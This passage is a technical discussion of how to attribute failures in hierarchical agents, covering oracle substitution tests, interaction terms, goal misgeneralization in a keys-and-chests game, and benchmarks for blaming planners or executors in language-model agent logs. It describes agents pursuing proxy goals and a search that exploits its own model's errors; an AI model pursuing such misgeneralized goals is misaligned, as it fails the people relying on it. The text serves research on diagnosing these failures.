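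The evidence doesn't show that any of these methods is best in general. HAC outperformed HIRO on all three robot tasks that Levy and colleagues compared. But unlike HIRO, HAC also relabels the goals that each level was pursuing, so its handling of missed subgoals may not explain the difference. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that HIRO's kind of relabelling did better than HAC's on a maze task, averaged over at least five runs. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, an agent that had to collect two keys before going to its goal failed to learn the task at all when the experimenters gave its manager ordinary hindsight records instead.

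### Testing all four combinations

Replacing one module at a time doesn't show whether the two modules' faults are separate or depend on each other. For that, an investigator needs to test all four combinations of learned and oracle modules on the same tasks. Suppose these are the success rates, in percent:

| | Learned worker | Oracle worker |
|---|---|---|
| Learned manager | 40 | 75 |
| Oracle manager | 70 | 100 |

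Replacing both modules gains 60 percentage points. If the investigator replaces the manager first, the manager accounts for 30 points and the worker for 30. If the investigator replaces the worker first, the worker accounts for 35 and the manager for 25. Averaging over the two orders gives the manager 27.5 points and the worker 32.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable summary here because each replacement helps by a similar amount whichever version of the other module the agent uses.

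In another agent, the average could be misleading:

| | Learned worker | Oracle worker |
|---|---|---|
| Learned manager | 10 | 20 |
| Oracle manager | 15 | 100 |

The same calculation gives the manager 42.5 points, the average of 5 and 80, and the worker 47.5, the average of 10 and 85. An engineer might expect to gain about 42 points by repairing the manager, but repairing the manager alone would gain only 5. This could happen if the manager usually sent the worker to fetch a useless key and the worker couldn't open doors. The agent would still get stuck at the door if only the manager were repaired, and would usually still fetch the useless key, though faster, if only the worker were.

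A third agent might score 10% with its own modules, 90% with either oracle and 95% with both. Each module would again get 42.5 points, but the engineer would need to repair only one of them. This could happen if the manager set subgoals slightly too far away for the worker, since either nearer subgoals or a stronger worker would solve most of the problem.

To tell these cases apart, the investigator can calculate the interaction:

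I = P(both oracles) − P(oracle manager only) − P(oracle worker only) + P(neither)

It is −5 for the first agent, 75 for the second and −75 for the third. A large positive value means much of the gain appears only when both modules improve, while a large negative value means improving one module makes improving the other less necessary.

The interaction can be positive even if the modules' errors are unrelated, since a task may need both a good subgoal and good execution. Suppose the manager chooses well on half the tasks, and the worker completes 40% of those. The four success rates would be 20%, 40%, 50% and 100%, and the interaction would be 30. An oracle manager would then double the success rate with either worker. In the second agent, an oracle manager multiplies the success rate by 1.5 with the learned worker and by 5 with the oracle worker, so the modules depend on each other more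 than unrelated errors would explain.

The interaction is also less certain than any one success rate because it combines four of them. If each rate in the first table came from 100 separate attempts, the standard error of the interaction would be about 8 percentage points, so an interaction of −5 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

The two oracles together may also fall short of 100%. The remaining failures come from something both replacements left in place, such as the time limit, the encoding or the definition of a subtask. An agent whose only command is "leave the room" would lose 9 steps in all four combinations.

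### A controller that suits its own planner

Grislain, Kappel and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), using retrained modules instead of oracles. Their robot agent, ORCHID, has a planner that generates images of intermediate states and a controller that moves the robot arm towards them. Both modules first learned from human demonstrations. The agent then practised, and the researchers trained new versions of both modules on its successful attempts. They kept the two sets of training data the same size so that extra data couldn't explain any difference.

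They measured how often the robot completed five tasks in a row, in percent:

| | Controller trained on human data | Controller trained on the agent's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner trained on human data | 29.0 | 33.4 |
| Planner trained on the agent's successes | 24.4 | 34.7 |

The new planner lowered success by 4.6 points with the old controller but raised it by 1.3 with the new one. The averaging rule attributes a loss of 1.65 points to retraining the planner and a gain of 7.35 to retraining the controller. An engineer who tested the new planner only with the old controller would probably have discarded it, even though the best combination includes it.

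The new planner's subgoals were easier for the old controller to reach, so unreachable subgoals don't explain the fall. Grislain and colleagues suggest that an image doesn't fully specify what the arm should do. The robot might approach an object from several angles that all match the image, but only some of them let it finish the task. The old controller had learned movements that suited plans based on human demonstrations, and they worked less well with the new plans.

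They also gave both controllers subgoals from expert demonstrations. On single tasks, the old controller succeeded 90.0% of the time and the new one 87.6%. A test with these oracle subgoals would rank the old controller higher, even though the new one works better with either learned planner. After three rounds of training, the agent succeeded 92.1% of the time with its own planner and 91.2% with the expert subgoals. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they show that a module's measured quality can depend on the module it is paired with.

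### Repairs that make the output worse

Engineers have similar trouble with other systems built from several learned parts. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. A detector listed words for things in the image, a language model turned them into possible sentences without access to the image, and a reranker chose the best one. People judged only 57.8% of the captions satisfactory.

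One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Any of the three components might have prevented the mistake.

Correcting one component could also make the caption worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people removed that word, the language model, which had seen few examples of teddy bears in glasses, produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues point out that a later component may compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, so fixing the earlier one can cause new errors. Similarly, a manager that has learned to set nearby subgoals for a weak worker could limit a better worker.

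Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrections and had people judge the new captions. Correcting the reranker improved the results by 27%, compared with 18% for the detector and 3% for the language model. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. The method also tests combinations of corrections, because correcting two components together may help when correcting either alone does not. Three components require testing eight combinations, compared with four for a manager and a worker.

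Their method covers systems in which information passes through the components in one direction. In a hierarchical agent, however, the worker's movements change the state that the manager reads next. If the worker wanders into an unfamiliar part of the maze, the manager may choose a bad subgoal that it would never have chosen on the normal route. An oracle worker would keep the agent on that route and prevent both errors, so the gain credited to the worker can come partly from preventing failures in which the manager also chose badly.

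## When the manager is at fault: wrong goal or wrong planning

Suppose an investigator has ruled out the shared faults, and an oracle manager clearly raises the success rate. The learned manager is choosing badly, but this doesn't yet show that it learned the wrong goal. A manager can have several parts, and an error in any of them can produce the same bad subgoal. In the key-and-door task, any of these errors could send the agent after the useless second key:

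| Part of the manager | What it does | Error that leads to "second key" |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Scores outcomes | It scores a second key as worth having in itself |
| Predictive model | Forecasts what a subgoal will lead to | It forecasts that the second key will open the door |
| Search | Generates and compares plans | It never tries a plan that goes straight to the door |
| Feasibility estimate | Rates whether the worker can reach a subgoal | It rates the door as out of reach |

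Only the error in the values looks like a wrong goal. With any of the other errors, the manager could score outcomes as its designers intended and still send the agent to the alcove. Even a faulty value function doesn't necessarily mean the goal is wrong, since HIQL's manager received the right goal as an input and still ranked distant states in the wrong order.

### A search that finds the model's mistakes

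The agent in *Mind the Gap*, called Hi-LeWM, had the right goal and chose bad subgoals anyway. It extends LeWorldModel (LeWM), a flat agent that plans from camera images. LeWM's encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and its predictive model forecasts how a sequence of movements will change that state. The agent then searches for the movements that minimize

‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

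where ẑ is the predicted final state and z_goal is the encoded image of the goal.

Hi-LeWM freezes this planner, uses it as the worker, and adds a manager that plans in macro-actions. A macro-action is a list of 32 numbers that summarizes a stretch of movement. One new network learns to encode recorded movements as macro-actions, and another learns to predict the state each macro-action leads to. The manager searches for the macro-actions whose predicted final state is closest to the goal, then gives the worker the first predicted state as its subgoal. The manager and the flat planner therefore share a goal and a measure of closeness.

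The main tests used PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Each goal was an image from later in a recorded demonstration. The flat planner succeeded 94.0% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75. With the manager added, the rates fell to 89.3%, 38.7% and 15.3%. At 50 steps, the same worker succeeded 73.3% of the time with correct subgoals from the recording, so the manager's subgoals probably caused much of the shortfall.

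To find out what was wrong with those subgoals, the experimenters had the manager's model forecast two waypoints in a row and compared them with the recorded states. These are the mean squared errors:

| How the model made its forecast | First waypoint | Second waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded macro-actions, with the true first waypoint supplied | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Recorded macro-actions, continuing from its own first forecast | 0.081 | 0.216 |
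| Macro-actions chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With recorded macro-actions, the model was fairly accurate, and its error grew along the route, as expected. With macro-actions from the search, the error was more than four times as large at the first waypoint but almost zero at the second. The search minimized the distance to the goal at the end of the plan, so it kept macro-actions for which the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal. The low final error therefore doesn't show that the agent would have arrived. The search's objective also didn't require a sensible first waypoint, which is the one the worker receives.

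A thorough search makes this problem worse. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will look about 3.2 better than it is, because the search selects for favourable errors. For goals 50 steps away, Hi-LeWM's manager tried 1,500 candidates in each of 40 rounds. It also searched freely among lists of 32 numbers, including lists unlike any the encoder had produced in training. Such a list may not match any possible sequence of movements, and then the model has no correct forecast to make.

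The goal was right, and the fault lies in the model and the search together. The model was inaccurate in places, and a less thorough search might never have found those mistakes.

However, the forecast errors measure distance from one recorded route, so a different but equally good first waypoint would also have a large error. Decoding the manager's subgoals into images gave blurred results that were hard to match to a location, which is some evidence that the subgoals were not equally good alternatives. But the decoder had learned from ordinary states, so a blurred image shows that a subgoal is unusual, not necessarily that it is unreachable.

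The diagnosis also fits some failures better than others. The 38.7% result came from a manager that planned only one macro-action ahead. Its first waypoint was also its last, so it couldn't have made one worse to improve the other. That manager would have picked whichever predicted state was closest to the goal, whether or not the worker could get there from its current position. The two-waypoint forecasts apply more directly to a version that planned two macro-actions ahead, which succeeded 35.3% of the time.

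### Keeping the search close to recorded behaviour

If free search was the problem, restricting it should help. The experimenters built a bank of macro-action sequences from the training recordings. Each candidate plan was a sequence drawn from this bank plus a small adjustment, and the search could improve only the adjustment. The goal, the predictive model and the worker stayed the same.

The manager could also use its plan in different ways. It could replan regularly and send only the first waypoint each time, or it could make one plan at the start and send the waypoints in order. These are the success rates on PushT, in percent, with the other planning settings held constant:

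| Distance to goal | How the manager planned | Free search | Restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | One macro-action, replanning | 38.7 | 48.7 |
| 50 steps | Two macro-actions, replanning | 35.3 | 34.7 |
| 50 steps | Two macro-actions, one fixed plan | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| 75 steps | One macro-action, replanning | 12.7 | 19.3 |
| 75 steps | Two macro-actions, replanning | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| 75 steps | Two macro-actions, one fixed plan | 15.3 | 22.0 |

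The restriction helped in five of the six cases, which supports the diagnosis. The size of the benefit depended heavily on when the manager replanned. At 50 steps, the restriction added 22 points with a fixed plan and nothing when a two-step manager kept replanning. At 75 steps, replanning worked better. *Mind the Gap* suggests that frequent replanning can disrupt a good plan, while a manager with a fixed plan cannot correct a bad one. The timing of plans is therefore another possible fault in the manager, separate from its goal, model and search range.

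The best restricted managers beat the flat planner by 11.3 points at 50 steps and 14.7 at 75. Some of that advantage may come from extra computation, because the flat planner tried 300 candidates per round and Hi-LeWM's worker tried 900 or 1,200. The hierarchical agent was also tested with more settings, and the best result was reported. The comparison between free and restricted search is more reliable because both used the same search budgets.

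Restricting the search in another way gave a similar result at the longest distance. The experimenters retrained the manager with a vocabulary of 128 fixed macro-actions, and its best success rate at 75 steps was 34%, compared with 20% for the original design. It did no better than the original at 50 steps. A vocabulary of 16 didn't help at either distance, perhaps because it left out useful movements.

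The restriction can also lower success rates. When a robot arm had to move a cube, a two-step manager that kept replanning succeeded 58.7% of the time at 75 steps with free search and 42.7% with the restriction. Limiting the search to recorded macro-actions may have excluded plans that would have worked. *Mind the Gap* also reports that a larger model had done much better with this kind of hierarchy on PushT, so the fault may be specific to small models.

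The agent still failed 26.7% of the 50-step tasks when given correct subgoals, which the oracle chose rather than the manager. If the oracle had split each task into two 25-step halves, and the worker had completed each half as often as it did separate 25-step tasks, it would have succeeded about 88% of the time (0.94²). A lower rate could mean that the worker often stopped close to the first subgoal but in a poor position for the next push. The recorded subgoals might also have become out of date once the block moved differently, as happened with the robot hand's oracle. Or the agent might have switched subgoals at the wrong moment. Testing a better worker, and an oracle that updates its subgoals, would help separate these causes.

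### Two managers that collect too many keys

The experimenters supplied Hi-LeWM's goal as an image, so a wrong goal was never a likely explanation. A wrong goal is much more plausible in the keys-and-chests game that Langosco and colleagues built. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

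Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards. The agent was a single network without a manager, but a hierarchical version could have a manager that selects the next key or chest and a worker that walks to it.

In a layout with ten keys and three chests, the agent already holds three keys, and the manager keeps naming more. An oracle that named the chests instead would let the same worker open all three quickly. The substitution test would therefore implicate the manager, and correctly so. But at least two different managers would give this result:

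- One values keys. It forecasts correctly that three keys will open three chests, but it scores each extra key as worth having.

- The other miscounts. It values only open chests, but it forecasts that each chest will take two keys, so it wants six.

Both managers would choose a fourth key as the subgoal, and the oracle would prevent both mistakes. Retraining the values would fix only the first manager, and retraining the predictive model would fix only the second.

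The difference also matters when the agent improves, because a better world model can make an agent with a biased reward model pursue the wrong goal more competently, as Ngo and colleagues warned. PlaNet is one agent with separate world and reward models. It generates many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and adds up the predicted rewards along the way.

Suppose the manager that values keys also has a poor map of the maze and wrongly predicts that walls block the way to five of the seven surplus keys. It collects the other two and then opens the chests. If an engineer corrects the map, it collects all seven and may run out of time before it opens any chests, which would lower the agent's score. Correcting the miscounting manager's prediction would raise its agent's score, because the agent would go to the chests as soon as it had three keys.

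### Tests that tell the managers apart

If the manager has separate models of this kind, the investigator can test each one by substitution. The investigator first replaces the manager's predictive model with the true rules of the game and keeps its values, then restores the original predictive model and replaces the values with ones that reward only open chests.

| Manager | True rules, original values | Original rules, chest-only values |
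|---|---|---|
| Values keys | Still collects surplus keys | Stops at three keys |
| Miscounts | Stops at three keys | Still collects surplus keys |
| Does both | Still collects surplus keys | Still collects surplus keys |

If neither replacement works alone, the investigator should try both together. If the agent still collects more than it needs, this suggests a fault in the search or the feasibility estimate. The manager may, for example, wrongly rate the chests as unreachable. The investigator should check the search in any case, since Hi-LeWM shows that a manager with the right goal and a reasonably accurate model can still choose bad subgoals because of how it searches.

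The investigator can also vary the length of the detour needed to reach a surplus key, without changing the manager. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each chest and loses 0.01 for each step, and the manager that values keys scores each one at 0.2. That manager should accept a detour of up to 20 steps for any key, however many the agent holds. The miscounting manager's limit depends on the number of keys. If the agent has three, this manager predicts that a fourth will open a second chest, so it should accept a detour of up to 100 steps, but if the agent has six, it should reject even a short detour for a seventh.

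| Key offered | Length of detour | Manager that values keys | Manager that miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 15 steps | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Fourth | 60 steps | Leaves it | Fetches it |
| Seventh | 15 steps | Fetches it | Leaves it |
| Seventh | 60 steps | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The informative layouts have a distant fourth key and a nearby seventh key. If the investigator offered only a nearby fourth key, the two managers would look identical.

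An even simpler test is to run the agent in a layout with keys but no chests. Ngo and colleagues define an agent as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the agent favours. They add in a note that a strict reading of "consistently" requires the agent to pursue the goal even when it isn't useful for anything else. Keys are useless without chests, so a manager that still sends the agent after them seems to value keys for their own sake.

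Even there, one kind of model error could look like valuing keys. During training there was a chest for every key, so a manager might learn to predict that another chest will always turn up. This manager values only chests, but it would collect every key it could reach, even in a layout with no visible chest. Varying how much reward the manager must give up to collect a key would distinguish it from one that values keys, but only if the investigator knew roughly how much keys were worth to each. Supplying the true rules should stop the unnecessary collecting, provided the manager has a separate predictive model to replace. Training on scarce keys makes this error at least as plausible as a belief that each chest takes two keys, so behaviour in the original test can't establish which fault the manager has.

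Retraining the agent may not settle whether its goal or its planning was wrong either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a grid version of the game with three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and ten keys and three chests in the test. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of their training levels had the test's proportions. Another method concentrated training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. When the experimenters calculated that best score exactly, the method largely prevented the problem even if only one level in 100,000 initially had surplus keys.

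These extra levels would help either manager. Surplus keys earn nothing in them, which would correct the manager's values, and chests run out, which would correct its forecast. An engineer who only wants a working agent may not care which fault was corrected, but the repair wouldn't reveal whether the old manager had valued keys or miscounted, or how it would have behaved in a different kind of layout.

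### Managers with no separate model

Many managers don't separate values from forecasts. If a manager has only a learned value function, it could assign a high value to holding a fourth key because it scores keys as rewards or because it predicts that the key will open another chest. With no separate predictive model to replace, the investigator has to change the layout and observe what the manager chooses.

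Inspecting the value function directly can still help. Langosco and colleagues did this for the CoinRun agent, which was trained with a critic, a network that estimates values. They compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. For the key-collecting manager, an investigator could compare the values of states that differ only in how many surplus keys the agent holds.

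However, the value function may not match what the agent does. In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values to states in which the agent was touching the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, the network that chose its actions took it through and onwards, as if its goal was simply to move right.

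A manager trained in the same way could have the same mismatch. Its value function might give surplus keys no value while the network that outputs subgoals still selects them. Editing the value function after training would then not change which subgoals the manager picks, because the agent uses that function only for learning. The investigator therefore needs to check which parts the manager uses to pick a subgoal before replacing any of them.

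### Where feasibility errors belong

The remaining part, the feasibility estimate, is the hardest to classify. Zhao's 2025 thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that errors in it involve both goal and capability misgeneralization. A wrong estimate is partly a failure to understand the agent's own abilities. But the estimate also determines which targets the agent favours, so the same error can make it pursue a target it should have rejected. Zhao concludes that better feasibility estimates reduce both kinds of misgeneralization.

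The keys-and-chests manager shows how this could happen. Suppose a chest stands across a gap that the worker can't cross. If the manager overestimates the worker's ability, it selects the chest as the subgoal, and the agent spends the episode stuck at the edge. That looks like a failure of capability. If the worker can cross the gap but the manager underestimates its ability, the manager rejects the chest and selects one key after another, all of which the agent collects efficiently. That looks like a wrong goal, although the manager values only chests. In both cases, the fault is in the manager's estimate of the worker's ability.

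Something similar may have happened in the original game, which displays the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these displayed keys. Its attraction to keys looks like a wrong goal, but the displayed keys could not be collected, and an agent stuck trying to reach them is no longer acting competently.

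A natural reply is that the two labels were meant to describe behaviour, whatever parts the agent has. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't mention a feasibility estimate or a predictive model. Zhao agrees that the distinction is sensible "from a behavioral standpoint" but says his own work starts from a different one. An agent stuck at the gap and an agent that collects surplus keys behave differently, so it is consistent to label them differently even if the same part caused both failures.

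This reply works, but it makes the label less useful for guiding repairs. By the behavioural definition, the manager that miscounts and the manager that values keys both show goal misgeneralization in the ten-key layout. Yet Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function. By that description, the miscounting manager has a capability problem, because it values the right thing but misunderstands how chests work.

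Their formal test wouldn't distinguish the managers either. The version they ran calculates how probable a path is for an agent that heads for a particular goal and sometimes moves at random. It doesn't cover an agent that heads for the right goal with a mistaken forecast. If an investigator added collecting keys to the test as a possible goal, the miscounting manager's path would count as evidence that it values keys.

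The thesis has the opposite difficulty because it classes goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning, by which Zhao means behaviour that results from false beliefs the agent can't reject. That fits the manager that miscounts, but the manager that values keys may have no false beliefs. It can correctly forecast that a fourth key will open nothing and still send the agent to fetch it. A perfect feasibility estimate wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can reach the keys.

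The behavioural definition can still distinguish the two managers if the investigator tests more layouts, because they act alike when a fourth key is nearby but differently when the agent already holds six. A label based on the ten-key layout alone describes only what the agent did there, so an engineer who used it to choose a repair could easily retrain the wrong part.

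## Assigning blame in a single failed episode

Success rates describe what usually goes wrong with an agent, which may not be what went wrong in a particular run. Suppose substitution tests show that the manager causes 70 of an agent's 100 failures and the worker causes the other 30. Someone who blames the manager every time will be right about 70 failures but won't know which ones. If the log of one failure shows a sensible subgoal at every stage, the worker probably caused that failure.

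A worker that performs well on separate subtasks can still be at fault. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent operating phone apps can reliably complete every part of a task separately and still fail when it has to combine them.

A reviewer therefore needs the log of the episode itself. For each subgoal, it should hold:

- the state when the manager chose, so that the reviewer can judge the choice by what was true at that moment
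- the subgoal, in the form the worker received
- the worker's actions and the states they led to
- the reason the subgoal ended (the worker reached it, the worker ran out of steps, the manager switched, or the episode ended)
- the outcome, read from the environment and not from the agent's own stopping rule

A log can easily omit why the agent stopped pursuing a subgoal. If the manager abandons "door" after three moves, a log without the reason makes it look as if the worker failed to reach the door.

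### Checking the subgoal before the worker

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that assigns blame in one episode at a time. They designed it to train agents with as little expert effort as possible. The expert can name a good subgoal in any state and a good action towards any subgoal. After each episode, the expert works through these steps:

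1. Check whether the agent completed the whole task. If it did, stop.
2. If it didn't, name the right subgoal for each state in which the manager made a choice.
3. Go through the manager's choices in order. If one differs from the expert's, the manager made the error, and the expert doesn't examine the worker from that point on.
4. If the choice matches, check only whether the worker reached the subgoal.
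5. If the worker missed it, the worker made the error, and the expert labels a good action for every state in that stretch.

The manager then trains on the expert's subgoals, and the worker trains on the labelled actions. In the run where the agent fetched the useless second key, the expert would approve "key", correct "second key" to "door", and stop there. In the run that ended against the alcove wall, the expert would approve both "key" and "door", see that the worker never reached the door, and label the worker's actions.

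The procedure saves effort because the expert can look at the final state to check whether the worker reached a subgoal. Le and colleagues count each such check as one unit of effort, and each labelled decision as one unit. If an episode has 20 subgoals of 20 moves each, labelling every move takes 400 units. Naming 20 subgoals, checking 20 stretches and labelling the moves in one of them takes 60. Leaving aside the effort of checking whether each episode succeeded, which both methods require, Le and colleagues prove an upper limit on the effort each method needs for training. The limit for their procedure is at most 60/400 of the limit for labelling every move. The proof assumes that the agent chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. Because these are upper limits, the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

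Le and colleagues tested the procedure on mazes of 16 rooms with lava between them, where the manager's subgoals were to enter a neighbouring room or go to the target. The expert was a program that calculated optimal routes. The agent approached 100% success on new mazes in fewer than 1,000 episodes. It needed only a fraction of the action labels that an agent without a hierarchy needed, though the saving is plotted without an exact number. Most of the action labels came early in training. Once the workers had mastered their subgoals, the expert mainly had to correct the manager.

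In the Montezuma's Revenge experiment, the workers learned by reinforcement learning and needed no action labels, so it gives no figure for labels saved. The expert's subgoals determined which experience each worker learned from. In a failed episode, the system stored a worker's experience only up to the manager's first wrong choice. In 81 of 100 runs, the workers learned the first three of four subgoals within 4 million frames, but in almost half the runs they never mastered the last one, opening the door. A rival agent, h-DQN, which used reinforcement learning at both levels, never mastered fetching the key, even when Le and colleagues gave it only the first two subgoals.

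Le and colleagues attribute the difference to h-DQN's bad subgoals, which filled its workers' training data with irrelevant experience. This supports checking the subgoal first. But h-DQN also had no expert to correct its manager, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from sorting the data.

### When the earliest fault is misleading

The procedure can blame the wrong module if the right subgoal comes too late. Suppose the agent picks up the key on move 8, but a faulty stopping rule keeps the subgoal "key" active until move 23. The manager then sets "door", and the worker walks straight towards the door, but the episode ends before it arrives. Both subgoals match the expert's, and the check on "key" passes because the agent is holding the key when that subgoal ends. Only the check on "door" fails, so the procedure blames the worker, even though it took an efficient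 route. This could happen in the maze experiments, where the agents learned when to stop as well as how to move.

An earlier mistake can also lead to a wrong subgoal. For example, the worker may wander into an unfamiliar part of the maze, where the manager then chooses a bad subgoal. If the worker still reached the subgoal it was given, it passes the check, and the procedure assigns all the blame to the manager even though both modules were at fault.

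A subgoal that differs from the expert's isn't always worse. If two routes through a maze are equally short, the expert will name one, and a manager that picks the other will appear to be wrong. The comparison also uses the perfect-worker standard, since the expert can carry out its own subgoals. If the manager picks the expert's subgoal and the present worker can't reach it, the procedure counts the subgoal as right and blames the worker for the failure. A human reviewer can avoid the first problem by asking whether the manager's choice was worse than the expert's, and the second by stating which worker the judgement assumes.

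### Planners and executors built from language models

Many recent agents use language models in both roles. The manager is usually called a planner and the worker an executor, and the subgoals are sentences. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) trains only the executor with reinforcement learning, first on recorded behaviour and then through practice. Its planner learns by imitating example subgoals. The other systems discussed below run existing language models without training them on the task.

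Park and Kwon think that long tasks often fail because of "objective drift", in which small execution errors add up until the agent's situation no longer fits its original intention. A reviewer who read only the end of the log of such a task might blame the planner for a subgoal that no longer made sense.

A planner's error can also be mistaken for an executor's. With one base model, Multi² scored 67.6% on familiar kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments, and 30.7% on unfamiliar kinds. With a smaller base model, letting the executor practise improved the results, particularly on unfamiliar tasks. Park and Kwon suggest that practice corrected execution errors where the subgoals didn't match how the environment behaved. But such a mismatch may be the planner's mistake, which the practised executor has learned to work around.

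A count of "planner-related" failures therefore means little without the rule used to classify them. Reviewers who compare each subgoal with the best one available to the current executor may find many more planner errors in the same logs than reviewers who blame the planner only for plainly absurd subgoals.

### Who is responsible for a loop

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for a common failure, where an agent repeats the same steps without making progress. Its method, CHIEF, uses a language model to divide a log into subtasks, write success criteria for each one and trace errors back to their source. If it finds a loop, it checks how the planner responded to the failures. It assigns the error to the planner if the planner kept issuing essentially the same instruction despite repeated signs of error, and to the executor if the planner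 proposed valid new approaches but the executor kept failing.

In one example, a planner needs information about version 2 of something. The executor reports that version 1 is out of date and supplies a link to version 2, but the planner keeps telling it to search for version 1, so CHIEF blames the planner. In another, the planner asks for a 24-hour, self-service print shop in a certain area. The executor ignores the self-service requirement, even after the planner points out the omission and repeats the requirement, so CHIEF blames the executor.

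In the print-shop example, blame depends on how the reviewer interprets the planner's correction. Wang and colleagues treat it as a reasonable change of strategy, but another reviewer could say it repeats the same instruction. After several failures, a planner that accounted for its executor's limits might have asked for a list of 24-hour shops and checked each one for self-service. By the present-worker standard, repeating an instruction that the executor keeps failing to carry out can be a selection error, even if the instruction is correct.

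CHIEF looks for the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition sensibly excludes mistakes from which the agent recovered. But no step qualifies if the run contains two errors that would each have caused the failure alone. CHIEF also relies on a language model to estimate what would have happened if the step had been corrected, instead of rerunning the task.

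### Plans lost in the handoff

Sometimes the planner produces a good plan and a competent executor doesn't follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, study this handoff as a separate possible point of failure. In their experiments, a language model chose one of four planning styles and wrote a plan. The styles were a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search among several candidate plans. A general-purpose executor then received the plan as text, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

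A rule-based checker tested whether the executor had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On three benchmarks covering household tasks, websites and software repairs, the executor followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of plans with six or seven.

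Oota and colleagues then built a separate executor for each style, which enforced the structure of the plan, and ran every task in all four styles. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48.0% of the time when the executor received the plan as text and 72.1% when a matching executor enforced the style the model had chosen. Using the search style for every task raised success to 91.8%. The first increase suggests that many failures came from the handoff, and the second suggests that the model often chose a poor style. However, the search style tries several plans and keeps the best-looking result, so part of its advantage comes from extra attempts. On the web tasks in a fourth benchmark, enforcing the chosen style didn't help DeepSeek-V4 (46.0%, compared with 47.2%).

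For a single episode, a reviewer can usefully check whether the executor departed from the plan before things went wrong. A departure doesn't show that the plan was bad or that the executor couldn't have followed it. The web agents that failed even with human plans may have failed some tasks by departing from those plans. But a departure may not have caused the failure, since the executor might have skipped a step that the task didn't need.

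Even deciding whether the executor followed a plan is difficult. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had answered "yes" half the time, this would correspond to agreeing on about 68% of the runs. The automatic checker agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.31 for one person and 0.34 for the other.

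### How accurate is the blame?

Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Experts had marked one agent and one step as responsible for each failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, used the same runs to test DuoTrace, a filter that picks out the most unusual 20% of steps and passes them, with their immediate context, to another attribution method. It worked best with a method called CORRECT. These are the percentages of correct answers:

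| Method | Hand-built teams: agent | Hand-built teams: step | Automatically built teams: agent | Automatically built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt with the whole log | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| FAMAS, which replays the task repeatedly | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |

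Finding the responsible agent is much easier than finding the responsible step. On the hand-built teams, whose logs are longer, CHIEF identified the right agent in about 45 of 58 runs but the right step in only 17. An engineer could use such a method to decide which module to examine, but would still have to read the log to find the step. CHIEF had the correct answer to each task in these tests. Without these answers, its accuracy in naming the agent fell to 72.4% and 68.8%. The two papers used different language models, so small differences between the last two rows mean little.

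FAMAS found the right step most often on the hand-built teams, which suggests that rerunning a task provides information that reading the log doesn't. It also used almost eight times as much text per run as CHIEF.

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible ones. Three experienced annotators independently reviewed 289 failed runs, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. All three annotators marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

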